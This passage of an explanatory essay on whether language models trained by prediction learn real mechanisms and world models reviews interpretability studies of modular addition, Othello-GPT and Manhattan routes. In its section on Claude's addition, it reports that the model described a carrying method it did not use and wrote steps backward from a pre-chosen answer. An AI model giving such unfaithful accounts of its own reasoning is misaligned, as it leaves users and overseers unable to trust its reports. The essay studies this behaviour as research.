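Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. No other prediction does better on average. The expected loss is the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the model's predictions. The divergence is never negative, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if the model gives exactly the posterior predictive probabilities in every context that can occur.

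In a simple example, one coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Somebody picks one at random, without saying which, and tosses it repeatedly. Before the first toss, the best prediction is a 0.5 chance of heads. Suppose the first two tosses are both heads. The first coin produces that result with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.01, so the posterior probability that the first coin was picked is 0.81/0.82, or 0.988. The chance of a third head is then 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or 0.890.

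A different program can produce the same predictions without calculating anything about coins. It counts the heads, subtracts the number of tails and calls the result $d$. Then it gives heads the probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 9^d + 0.1}{9^d + 1}$$

For two heads, $d$ is 2 and the answer is again 0.890. For short sequences, a third program could look up the answer in a table. The table would need about a million entries for sequences of 20 tosses. All three programs have the same loss on these sequences, so training on the loss alone could not distinguish between them.

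The theorem does partly constrain a program's internal workings. An optimal program has to treat two heads and three heads differently because they require different predictions. The difference $d$ contains the same information as the posterior, since each extra head multiplies the odds on the first coin by nine. One could therefore say that the counting program represents which coin is likely. But a machine with no hidden coin could produce tosses with the same statistics by using the formula to set the chance of heads on each toss. No one could tell from the tosses alone whether there were two coins, so a perfect predictor doesn't need a true account of how its data arose.

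### Beliefs about a changing hidden state

Unlike the hidden coin, the situation a story describes keeps changing. The simplest standard model of a changing cause is a hidden Markov model. It has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer who sees the tokens but not the states can keep a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

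Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. The first digit turns out to be 1. This rules out the state that always emits 0, and makes the state that always emits 1 twice as likely as the one that emits a random digit. Each state then moves on. The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the next digit being the random one and 1/3 to its being the fixed 0. If the second digit is also 1, the observer knows that a 0 comes next. In matrix form, the update from a belief state $\eta$ after seeing token $x$ is

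$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting $x$. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Belief states can differ even when they give the same prediction for the next token. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit following that one is certain to be 0 after "01", but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 after "10". A network that reads one digit at a time and keeps only a running summary would need to preserve this difference to predict later digits well. A transformer can look back at the earlier digits, so it is less obvious that it must preserve the difference. Shai and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the claim that transformers do so as a hypothesis to test.

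Researchers trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and looked for the belief states in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. In their main experiment the process had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The possible belief states form a fractal. A linear probe recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers at each position, and the fit improved during training. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the recovered pattern collapsed to the centre, so the probe was not simply imposing a fractal on arbitrary activity.

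A second process emitted two random digits followed by a third that was 1 if the two differed and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give identical next-token predictions. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while differences in next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The network had therefore kept information that was irrelevant to predicting the next token. This information was spread over several layers and was partly lost in the last one, which only has to produce the next-token prediction.

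These results are stronger evidence than correct predictions alone, but the theorem did not guarantee them. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so training found one of several possible solutions. The processes they studied had only three to five hidden states, and they did not test whether the network used its belief states or how it calculated them.

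### How transformers track beliefs

The update formula processes tokens one at a time, but a transformer processes earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer handles this on the three-state process. Its attention mechanism started from the belief an observer would have before seeing any tokens, then added a separate correction for each earlier token. Each step back multiplied the correction's weight by a constant factor. For one version of the process this factor was 0.55, so a token five steps further back had about 5% of the weight.

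Adding independent corrections differs from applying Bayes' theorem, because the proper effect of a token depends on the tokens before it. The activity after the attention step also formed a fractal, but visibly the wrong one. The rest of the layer then transformed it into something close to the correct pattern of belief states. So this network produced nearly Bayesian results through a calculation shaped by its architecture, not by applying the formula step by step.

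Belief states also quickly become too large to store directly. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a general belief about them takes 242 numbers. If the processes are independent, two numbers for each are enough, or ten in total. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained a transformer on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent three-state processes, without any indication that there were five. Training reduced the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in its activity from about 100 to 11.

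They then replaced some tokens with random ones. Since an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about the five processes become connected, and the best predictions require more than ten numbers. The networks still adopted the ten-dimensional form within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded it to recover the lost accuracy. Shai and his co-authors interpret this as a preference for dividing the world into parts. Alternatively, learning the separate parts may simply reduce loss the most early in training. In either case, the best possible predictor would have been a poor guide to what these networks computed at that stage.

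Neither finding shows that a network uses the beliefs a probe can read. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by editing those beliefs. They trained transformers on the combined output of two simple simulated agents that responded to each other. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way from the original predictions to those of a Bayesian observer with the substituted belief. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions. The method did not work for every process they tried.

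Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any pair of interleaved sequences, whatever produced it, has the same statistics as some pair of agents responding to each other. So if a network represents its data as two agents, that description is useful, but it doesn't establish that two agents produced the data. Likewise, the coin tosses could not show whether a hidden coin existed.

All of these experiments used artificial data, for which researchers could calculate the correct belief states exactly. Nobody can do this for English. Shai and his co-authors on the 2024 paper expect that the full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model would have to compress it and lose some information. The experiments show that next-token training can produce representations of hidden causes, sometimes detailed ones. They provide less evidence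 about which causes a large language model tracks. Experiments on board games and other domains test that more directly.

### Learning from examples as inference about the source

The mathematics of the two coins may also explain in-context learning. If training texts come from many sources, the examples in a prompt can serve as evidence, like coin tosses, of which kind of text the model is continuing. This would explain why even examples with wrong answers can help.

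Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues developed this explanation in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). A prompt that strings together unrelated examples is unlike most training text. They proved that a predictor with the right probabilities for the training text will still identify the source from enough examples, provided that the sources differ enough to outweigh the unusual transitions between examples. To test this, they trained transformers and an older kind of network on about 10 million tokens generated from a mixture of five hidden Markov models. Both learned in context. Both failed on prompts from sources absent from training, as one would expect if they were selecting among known sources. In some settings, giving no examples worked better than giving a few.

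Transformers can also learn to predict data from sources they never saw in training, according to *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023). They trained transformers to predict numbers from linear rules with eight weights, giving up to 16 noisy examples of a rule in each sequence. All the rules in training came from a fixed pool. The best predictor for this data compares the examples with every rule in the pool and averages the rules according to how well they fit. With small pools, the transformers behaved much like this predictor and failed on new rules. Once the pool contained tens of thousands of rules, they behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that is optimal when the rule's weights are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution.

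These transformers could therefore handle rules that never occurred in training. But the pool was still finite, so comparing the examples with the pool would have been the best way to predict the training data. The transformers generalised because they did not reach that optimum. This complicates the positive argument, whose premise is that a model's abilities come from being close to the best predictor.

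In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues tried to explain both memorisation and generalisation by modelling a network's predictions as a weighted average of two predictors. The memorising predictor is based only on the training tasks, and the generalising one on the wider distribution they came from. Each predictor's share of the average depends on how well it fits the data and how complex it is. With three kinds of artificial task, this account predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. On this account, a larger variety of tasks favours generalisation because memorising more tasks takes a more complex solution. The account is still Bayesian, but it adds a preference for simplicity that the loss formula does not contain. It needs no access to a network's weights, so it describes what the network predicts, not how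 it computes those predictions.

### How close training gets to the optimum

The positive argument so far assumes the best predictor with unlimited memory and computing power. A system with limited memory can predict almost as well as its memory allows and still fail badly. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial languages in which each text grows from a branching tree. In one of them, every node differs in colour from its parent, and the text lists only the colours at the ends of the branches. A valid text has to be consistent with some such colouring of the whole tree.

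Gaitonde and colleagues proved that, when the tree has enough branches relative to the number of colours, a predictor limited to a short stretch of recent text will almost always produce an impossible sequence, even if it predicts as well as that stretch allows. They compare this to a program whose individual functions compile although the whole does not. Trained transformers with short contexts behaved as the theory predicted. A small working memory that the predictor can read and update removes the limit, and it has to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. Transformers trained to keep such a memory by writing intermediate notes matched the true language closely. In this setting, a system without such a memory could make near-optimal predictions and still fail to capture the whole structure.

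Even without such limits, the loss may contain very little incentive to learn a particular inference. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of reasoning, which raises the right token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The gain at that token is ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. Averaged over all tokens, it is only

$$\frac{\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0002 \text{ nats}$$

A model could gain as much by raising the probability of a common token, one that makes up 5% of the text, from 0.5 to 0.5022. A model whose loss was 0.001 nats above the minimum, which would be extraordinarily close, could still lack four such kinds of reasoning. Nobody can check how close a real model is, because the exact entropy of human text is unknown. Models with the same average loss can also differ in ability. As a small illustration, larger models in experiments by Xie and colleagues learned better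 from examples in the prompt than smaller models with the same training loss.

Training may still produce rare kinds of reasoning. In 15 trillion tokens, a case that occurs once in 10,000 would occur 1.5 billion times. Each occurrence also produces a large gradient, because the model has given the right token only a tenth of the probability. How much a mechanism lowers the loss depends on how many of these cases it handles. If they require 10,000 unrelated tricks, each trick lowers the average loss by only about 0.00000002 nats. If a general inference method works for all of them, and for a thousand other equally common kinds of case, it could lower the loss by about 0.2 nats. The objective therefore gives much stronger reason to expect general methods that help with many texts than competence at any particular rare task, provided that such methods exist and that training can find them.

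The murderer's name is an extreme case. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, solving the crime reduces a model's total loss by 1.97 nats, or about 0.00002 nats per token. Most of what a model needs to solve it, such as keeping track of who was where and who lied, also helps to predict ordinary sentences throughout the book, so training reinforces those abilities in many other places. The final deduction reduces the loss very little by itself, and a model could predict nearly all of the novel as well as possible and still name the wrong murderer.

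## Why one objective can produce different mechanisms

The three coin-tossing programs made the same predictions by different methods, so they had the same loss. A trained network's low loss on the training data doesn't determine its function, the full assignment of outputs to inputs, because the network could do different things with other inputs. Even the function doesn't determine the algorithm, the steps by which the network gets from an input to its output. "It only memorises" and "it really adds" are both claims about algorithms, so an argument for either that starts from the training objective has to establish both which function the network computes and how it computes it.

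### A table and a rule

Suppose a learner is trained to give the last digit of the sum of two one-digit numbers, so that for 7 and 8 the answer is 5. It trains on 70 of the 100 ordered pairs. One program stores the 70 answers in a table and, for any other pair, spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits. Another program adds the numbers and keeps only the last digit. Both give the right answer a probability of 1 on every training pair, so both have a training loss of zero. On the other 30 pairs, the adding program is still perfect, while the table has an average loss of 2.30 nats and would guess about three answers right. A function that fits the training data could give any of ten answers for each of the 30 unseen pairs, so 10³⁰ different functions have the same training loss of zero.

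Now suppose the learner trains on all 100 pairs. The completed table and the rule then give the same answer for every pair, so no test that only checks answers to one-digit sums can distinguish them. Other programs would pass too. One could start at the first number on a dial numbered 0 to 9 and step forward by the second. Another could store only 55 answers, because order doesn't matter in addition. To find out which program is running, someone has to look inside it, for example by disabling parts of it. Erasing one entry in the full table spoils one answer, whereas disabling the rule's step that drops the ten spoils all 45 answers where the sum is ten or more.

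The completed table is like a tiny version of Ned Block's imagined machine, now called Blockhead, which converses by looking up stored replies. Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that Blockhead would not be intelligent, although it would converse as well as a person. This verdict rests on psychologism, the view that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces its behaviour. Someone who rejects psychologism, and thinks that good enough behaviour simply is intelligence, can ignore the difference between the function a system computes and the algorithm it uses. Most people on either side of the dispute about language models can't ignore it, because they argue about what the models "really" do.

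Millière and Buckner propose treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis for language models, to be assumed until evidence rules it out. Animal psychologists similarly try to exclude reflexes and simple conditioning before they credit an animal with insight. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because deep networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no pattern to find. A literal table for all of language would be far too big, as the earlier count of four-token sequences showed. But a model could still retrieve some answers and work out others, and its overall loss would not be enough to tell which.

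### Equal loss, unequal ability

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models that had the same loss but differed in what they could do afterwards. They generated artificial text, some of it from a random grammar that builds each sentence as a tree, so that they could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. Their models predicted a hidden token from the text on both sides of it, a task closely related to next-token prediction. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's representations to identify the grammatical category at a particular place in the tree.

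| Predictor | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Network with adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial training had an extra objective, designed to worsen performance on the later tasks without affecting the predictions. The table is the most informative case because it has the lowest possible loss but did worst on both tasks. To test it, Liu and colleagues gave the classifier the correct probabilities in place of a network's representations. The probabilities may well contain the information about the tree, but in a form that a simple classifier can't use.

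All three losses are within 0.010 nats of the minimum, so the three predictors compute almost the same function on this text. They differ mostly in how they represent it, and that difference affected how they performed on new tasks. At nearly equal loss, larger networks also beat smaller ones by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points on the later tasks, depending on the kind of text. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped improving. Real language models appear to be far from the minimum, so I would not expect the same percentages for them. Still, the experiment refutes the general claim that equally good predictors must have learned equally useful things.

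### From memorising to adding

The digit task is an example of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a limit, like the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition that wraps around at 113. The network saw two numbers and an equals sign and had to predict the answer. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and soon got all of these right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

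By taking the network apart, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it added. It had learned to represent each number as an angle. With a limit of ten instead of 113, each unit would be 36 degrees, so 7 would be at 252 degrees and 8 at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. The network adds angles by means of trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

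It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

A single circle would separate neighbouring answers poorly. With $k=1$, the right answer scores 1 and the next number up scores 0.998. The network therefore used five circles, on which the numbers advance in steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places. If the five circles are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

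Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

They could then follow the method through training. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the unseen ones, but the training answers depended increasingly on the five frequencies. After that, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply. So the network spent about 8,000 passes replacing one mechanism with another without a visible change in either loss curve.

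Weight decay drove the replacement. This common addition to training shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it helps lower the loss. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the angle method, so weight decay favoured the angle method. The networks never generalised on this task without weight decay or some similar pressure. When they were trained on more pairs, they generalised without the delay.

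### The clock and the pizza

Networks that have learned to add may still use different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small transformers on addition that wraps around at 59. Some used the angle method, which the paper calls the Clock. Others placed the numbers on a circle but took the point halfway between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network can get the sum by identifying that line. The paper calls this method the Pizza because the regions around these lines look like slices.

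On the dial of ten, the halfway point between 7 and 8 is straight down from the centre (at 270 degrees) and the one between 1 and 4 is straight up (at 90 degrees). Both are on the vertical line, which stands for 5. Unlike the Clock, the Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The halfway point between 2 and 7 is the centre, and so is the one between 3 and 8, although the sums are different. The centre is on every line, so it doesn't identify the sum. A dial of 59 has no exact opposites, but it has near ones, and a Pizza network makes up for them by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues cut one such network down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and the intact network made no mistakes.

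The score that a Pizza circle gives an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a-b)}{59}\right)\right|$$

In the researchers' main example of a Pizza network, the formula with this factor accounted for about 99% of the variation in each isolated circle's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. So the two kinds of network always rank the same answer highest, but not with equal confidence. The network's design largely determined which method appeared. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, and it dominated when attention was strong. The Pizza needs little more than absolute values, which the other layers can easily compute, and wider networks tended to use it. Many networks used neither method, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had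 arranged the numbers in circles at all.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem implies that you can identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only one candidate is in all the groups. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

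In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and also examined two of the original ones. The supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped arrangement in its first layer as the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, did produce a different, doughnut-shaped arrangement, though the disc is a flattened projection of it.

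I find this correction persuasive about the Clock and the Pizza, but different algorithms can still compute the same function. A memorised table, for example, would be a different algorithm from either on any reasonable description. The correction does show that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the level of detail we choose. If two people add by carrying, one on paper and one on an abacus, whether they use the same method depends on why we are asking.

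### How Claude adds

*Circuit Tracing* describes attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic developed to study models much larger than the small networks that only do addition. They first train a replacement model, in which more interpretable components imitate some of the original layers. Each component responds to something a person can often name, such as "a number ending in 6". For a given prompt, the graph shows which components were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the output. Because the graph describes the replacement, it is only a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers have to check it by intervening in the original.

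*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum while another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get the answer. For instance, if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

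So Claude has something like the digit table from the start of this section, and uses it as one part of a method that also works for longer numbers. It both looks up and calculates, like a child who adds 36 and 59 on paper and remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The unusual part of Claude's method is that it uses a rough estimate instead of carrying.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, which is how people explain addition in the text it learned from. The model apparently learned to explain addition from those explanations and to do addition by having to produce correct sums, and nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method. This supports the earlier suspicion that a model's reports about itself are weak evidence, in a case where researchers could compare the report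 with the computation.

The steps a model writes out can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a case in which Claude chose the final answer to a calculation first and then found steps that led to it, much as it picks a rhyme before writing the line. Such steps can look just like a genuine calculation.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, describes a less methodical process. It traces language models' arithmetic to a small set of neurons that each follow a crude rule, such as responding when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but more of them support the right answer than any other. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics, and distinguish it from both an algorithm and memorising. The difference from Lindsey and colleagues' account may be partly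 one of emphasis, since a rough estimate combined with a last digit could also be described as two heuristics. Enough overlapping heuristics can get nearly every sum right in the range they cover, but they should start to fail on longer or stranger numbers, where a general procedure should keep working.

The space and precision a representation needs may affect whether a network learns it. For example, a 2025 study found that Claude tracks the number of characters in a line with a curve in six dimensions. In his essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes this curve as a compromise between two other designs. A model could reserve a separate dimension of its activity for each count, but that would take about 100 dimensions. It could also use a single dimension whose value rises with the count, but the network can't handle such fine differences in one value. Alexander calls his explanation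 half-hearted, and it's a layman's account. If it is roughly right, all three designs would keep the same count, and the model learned the one that suited its limited space and precision.

### What selects among the solutions

When several solutions fit equally well, something other than the loss determines which one a learner adopts. This is called the learner's inductive bias, and the experiments with small networks show several sources of it.

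The architecture makes some computations easier to implement than others, as the effect of attention on the Clock and the Pizza suggests. It can also have effects that nobody understands yet. McCracken and colleagues found that the simplest networks, with one hidden layer and fixed codes for the input numbers, learn all 29 possible frequencies when addition wraps around at 59. Adding a second hidden layer, or letting the network learn its own codes, reduces this to a handful, and they write that they don't know why.

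Chance also affects which mechanism a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a theoretical paper from 2026, uses a "lottery ticket" mechanism to explain why particular frequencies emerge. A lottery ticket is generally a part of the network whose random starting weights give it an early advantage, which training then amplifies. Two runs on identical data may therefore end up with different frequencies.

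The data narrow down the function. In the digit example, each additional training pair rules out nine tenths of the functions that still fit. More varied data also favour general methods over memorising, as in the regression experiments of the previous section. But once the data cover every case, adding more can't help decide between algorithms.

The optimiser also affects which solution a network reaches. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the random noise in ordinary training moves a network already at the lowest loss towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. In their experiments, flatter networks also did better on the later tasks. A toy language of brackets suggests why. Every sentence has as many opening as closing brackets, and the model has to guess a hidden one. It could do this with a large number of random features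 that together fit all the sentences, or by counting brackets to find which kind is one short. Both methods give perfect predictions, but the researchers proved that the flattest solution can also be used to count brackets in any string.

Flatness and weight decay both favour solutions that are simple in some sense, but whether the simplest solution is the true rule depends on the training data. Suppose the digit learner had seen only the 55 pairs whose sum is below ten. The simplest rule that fits them all is ordinary addition, with no step that drops the ten, and it would fail on all 45 remaining pairs. In real text, a shallow association may likewise be the simplest rule that fits most cases.

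### What this does to both arguments

Nanda's network went from memorising answers to computing them with trigonometry in a single training run, with the same loss formula throughout. The objective alone therefore doesn't imply either mechanism, and critics can't conclude that a model is mere statistics just because it learned by predicting. A critic could fairly reply that a network which sees the same few thousand sums ten thousand times is a poor model of pretraining on the web. But then the argument has to rest on evidence about language models, and the evidence on addition shows that Claude uses neither the school procedure nor a list of remembered sums. Claude has also had post-training, so this finding doesn't show that pretraining alone produced its method.

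For the same reason, good predictions don't prove that a model is really reasoning. Liu's table had a perfect loss but was the least useful of the three predictors, and some networks predict well in a domain without having a coherent model of it. Optimists who say that a low loss must come from understanding are assuming that training found a solution that involves understanding, but inductive bias might have led it to a different one.

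A model's mistakes don't settle which mechanism it uses any more than its successes do. Millière and Buckner point out that people readily excuse human errors as lapses of attention or memory that leave the underlying ability intact, and that a model's errors might sometimes deserve the same treatment. For example, the Pizza network that had lost all but one of its circles got two out of three sums wrong while still using a general method for adding. Nanda's network, early in its training, got all its training sums right without using a general method.

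## Whether predictors learn models of the world

A world model is an internal representation of a domain's state and workings that a system uses to make predictions or act in that domain. Claims that a network has a world model can differ considerably in strength. The weakest is that researchers can decode information about the domain from the network's activity. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information to produce its output. The strongest is that the information forms one coherent model, which carries over to new tasks.

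These claims need different evidence. A probe can support the weakest claim if it does better than both a probe on an untrained network and a simple guess from the input. The second claim needs an intervention. Coherence is the hardest to show. A network with a coherent model should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same situation, and it should learn new tasks in the domain more easily than a network without the model.

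### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of games. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token. The network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours.

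Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 tournament games. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the model was memorising games, they trained a further version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

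The moves show directly which squares are full, but the colours are harder to work out because a disc can flip several times. A probe made of a small two-layer network got 1.7% of the squares wrong on the trained model and 26.2% wrong on an untrained one. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the model's activity, always got at least 20% wrong. This left open the possibility, also raised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the more powerful two-layer probe had worked out the board itself instead of reading it from the model.

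Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt. They trained linear probes to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the probes got 99.6% of the squares right. Linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%, because "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones. To identify black discs, a probe would have to combine "mine" with "odd" and "yours" with "even", which no single weighted sum can do. Encoding discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

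*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked these probes against a stricter baseline, which predicts the board from where discs were placed and ignores flips. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" achieved 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. They changed the network's activity until the probe decoded a different disc on one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 edits, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors (illegal moves plus missed legal ones), compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Nanda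 and colleagues got similar results by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activity. These results are strong evidence that the network uses its board representation to predict moves.

Li and colleagues got the best results by editing five layers, because later layers partly restored the original board from the earlier moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the network's activity to scratch paper on which several layers gradually write the board while reading from it.

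How the network works out the board is less clear. On the standard account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, it often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it gets the full board right. They suggest that it may also have simpler methods for nearly full boards. Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer the network in 2024 concluded that it probably computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area, like the heuristics other researchers found in arithmetic. They could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm.

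These local rules could together produce an accurate board, which the network then uses. Some people take the rules as evidence against a world model, but they describe how the network computes the board, while the interventions test how it uses the board afterwards. The rules do make it less certain that the board would stay accurate in games unlike those in training.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

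Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping any record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of situations.

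They therefore proposed measures based on longer continuations. Compression measures how far the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. Distinction measures whether, given two sequences that lead to different situations, the model finds the continuations that are legal after only one of them. A perfect model scores 1 on both.

Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each text gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N" or "SW". Some networks trained on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the lengths of the streets, and some on random walks. The network trained on the shortest routes was very good at its task, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.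 The other measures gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Current intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with noise | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers also reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when they could not fit a route to the real ones. Even the random-walk network's map had streets at impossible angles and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

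One test of detours gave each turn a small chance of being replaced by the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. With a 1% chance, the share of valid routes from the network trained on noisy shortest routes fell from 96% to 64%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 4%. The share fell much less for the random-walk network. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, while the one trained on tournament games did badly.

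In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas disputed the conclusion about the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found a largely faithful map inside the network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, when a taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced its encoded position with another intersection, where a different turn was correct. The network chose the turn that was correct from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% when the replacements were random intersections.

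The network also represented the direction of the destination. Without this representation, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The network thus used different representations to follow the streets and to head toward the destination.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to interference. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. Routes typically started 9 moves from the destination in training but 32 moves away in the reconstruction test. After many moves, with the destination still far off, the signal for the taxi's current position weakened. The signal for an overlapping intersection could then become stronger, and the network might choose a turn that was legal only there. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the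 share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

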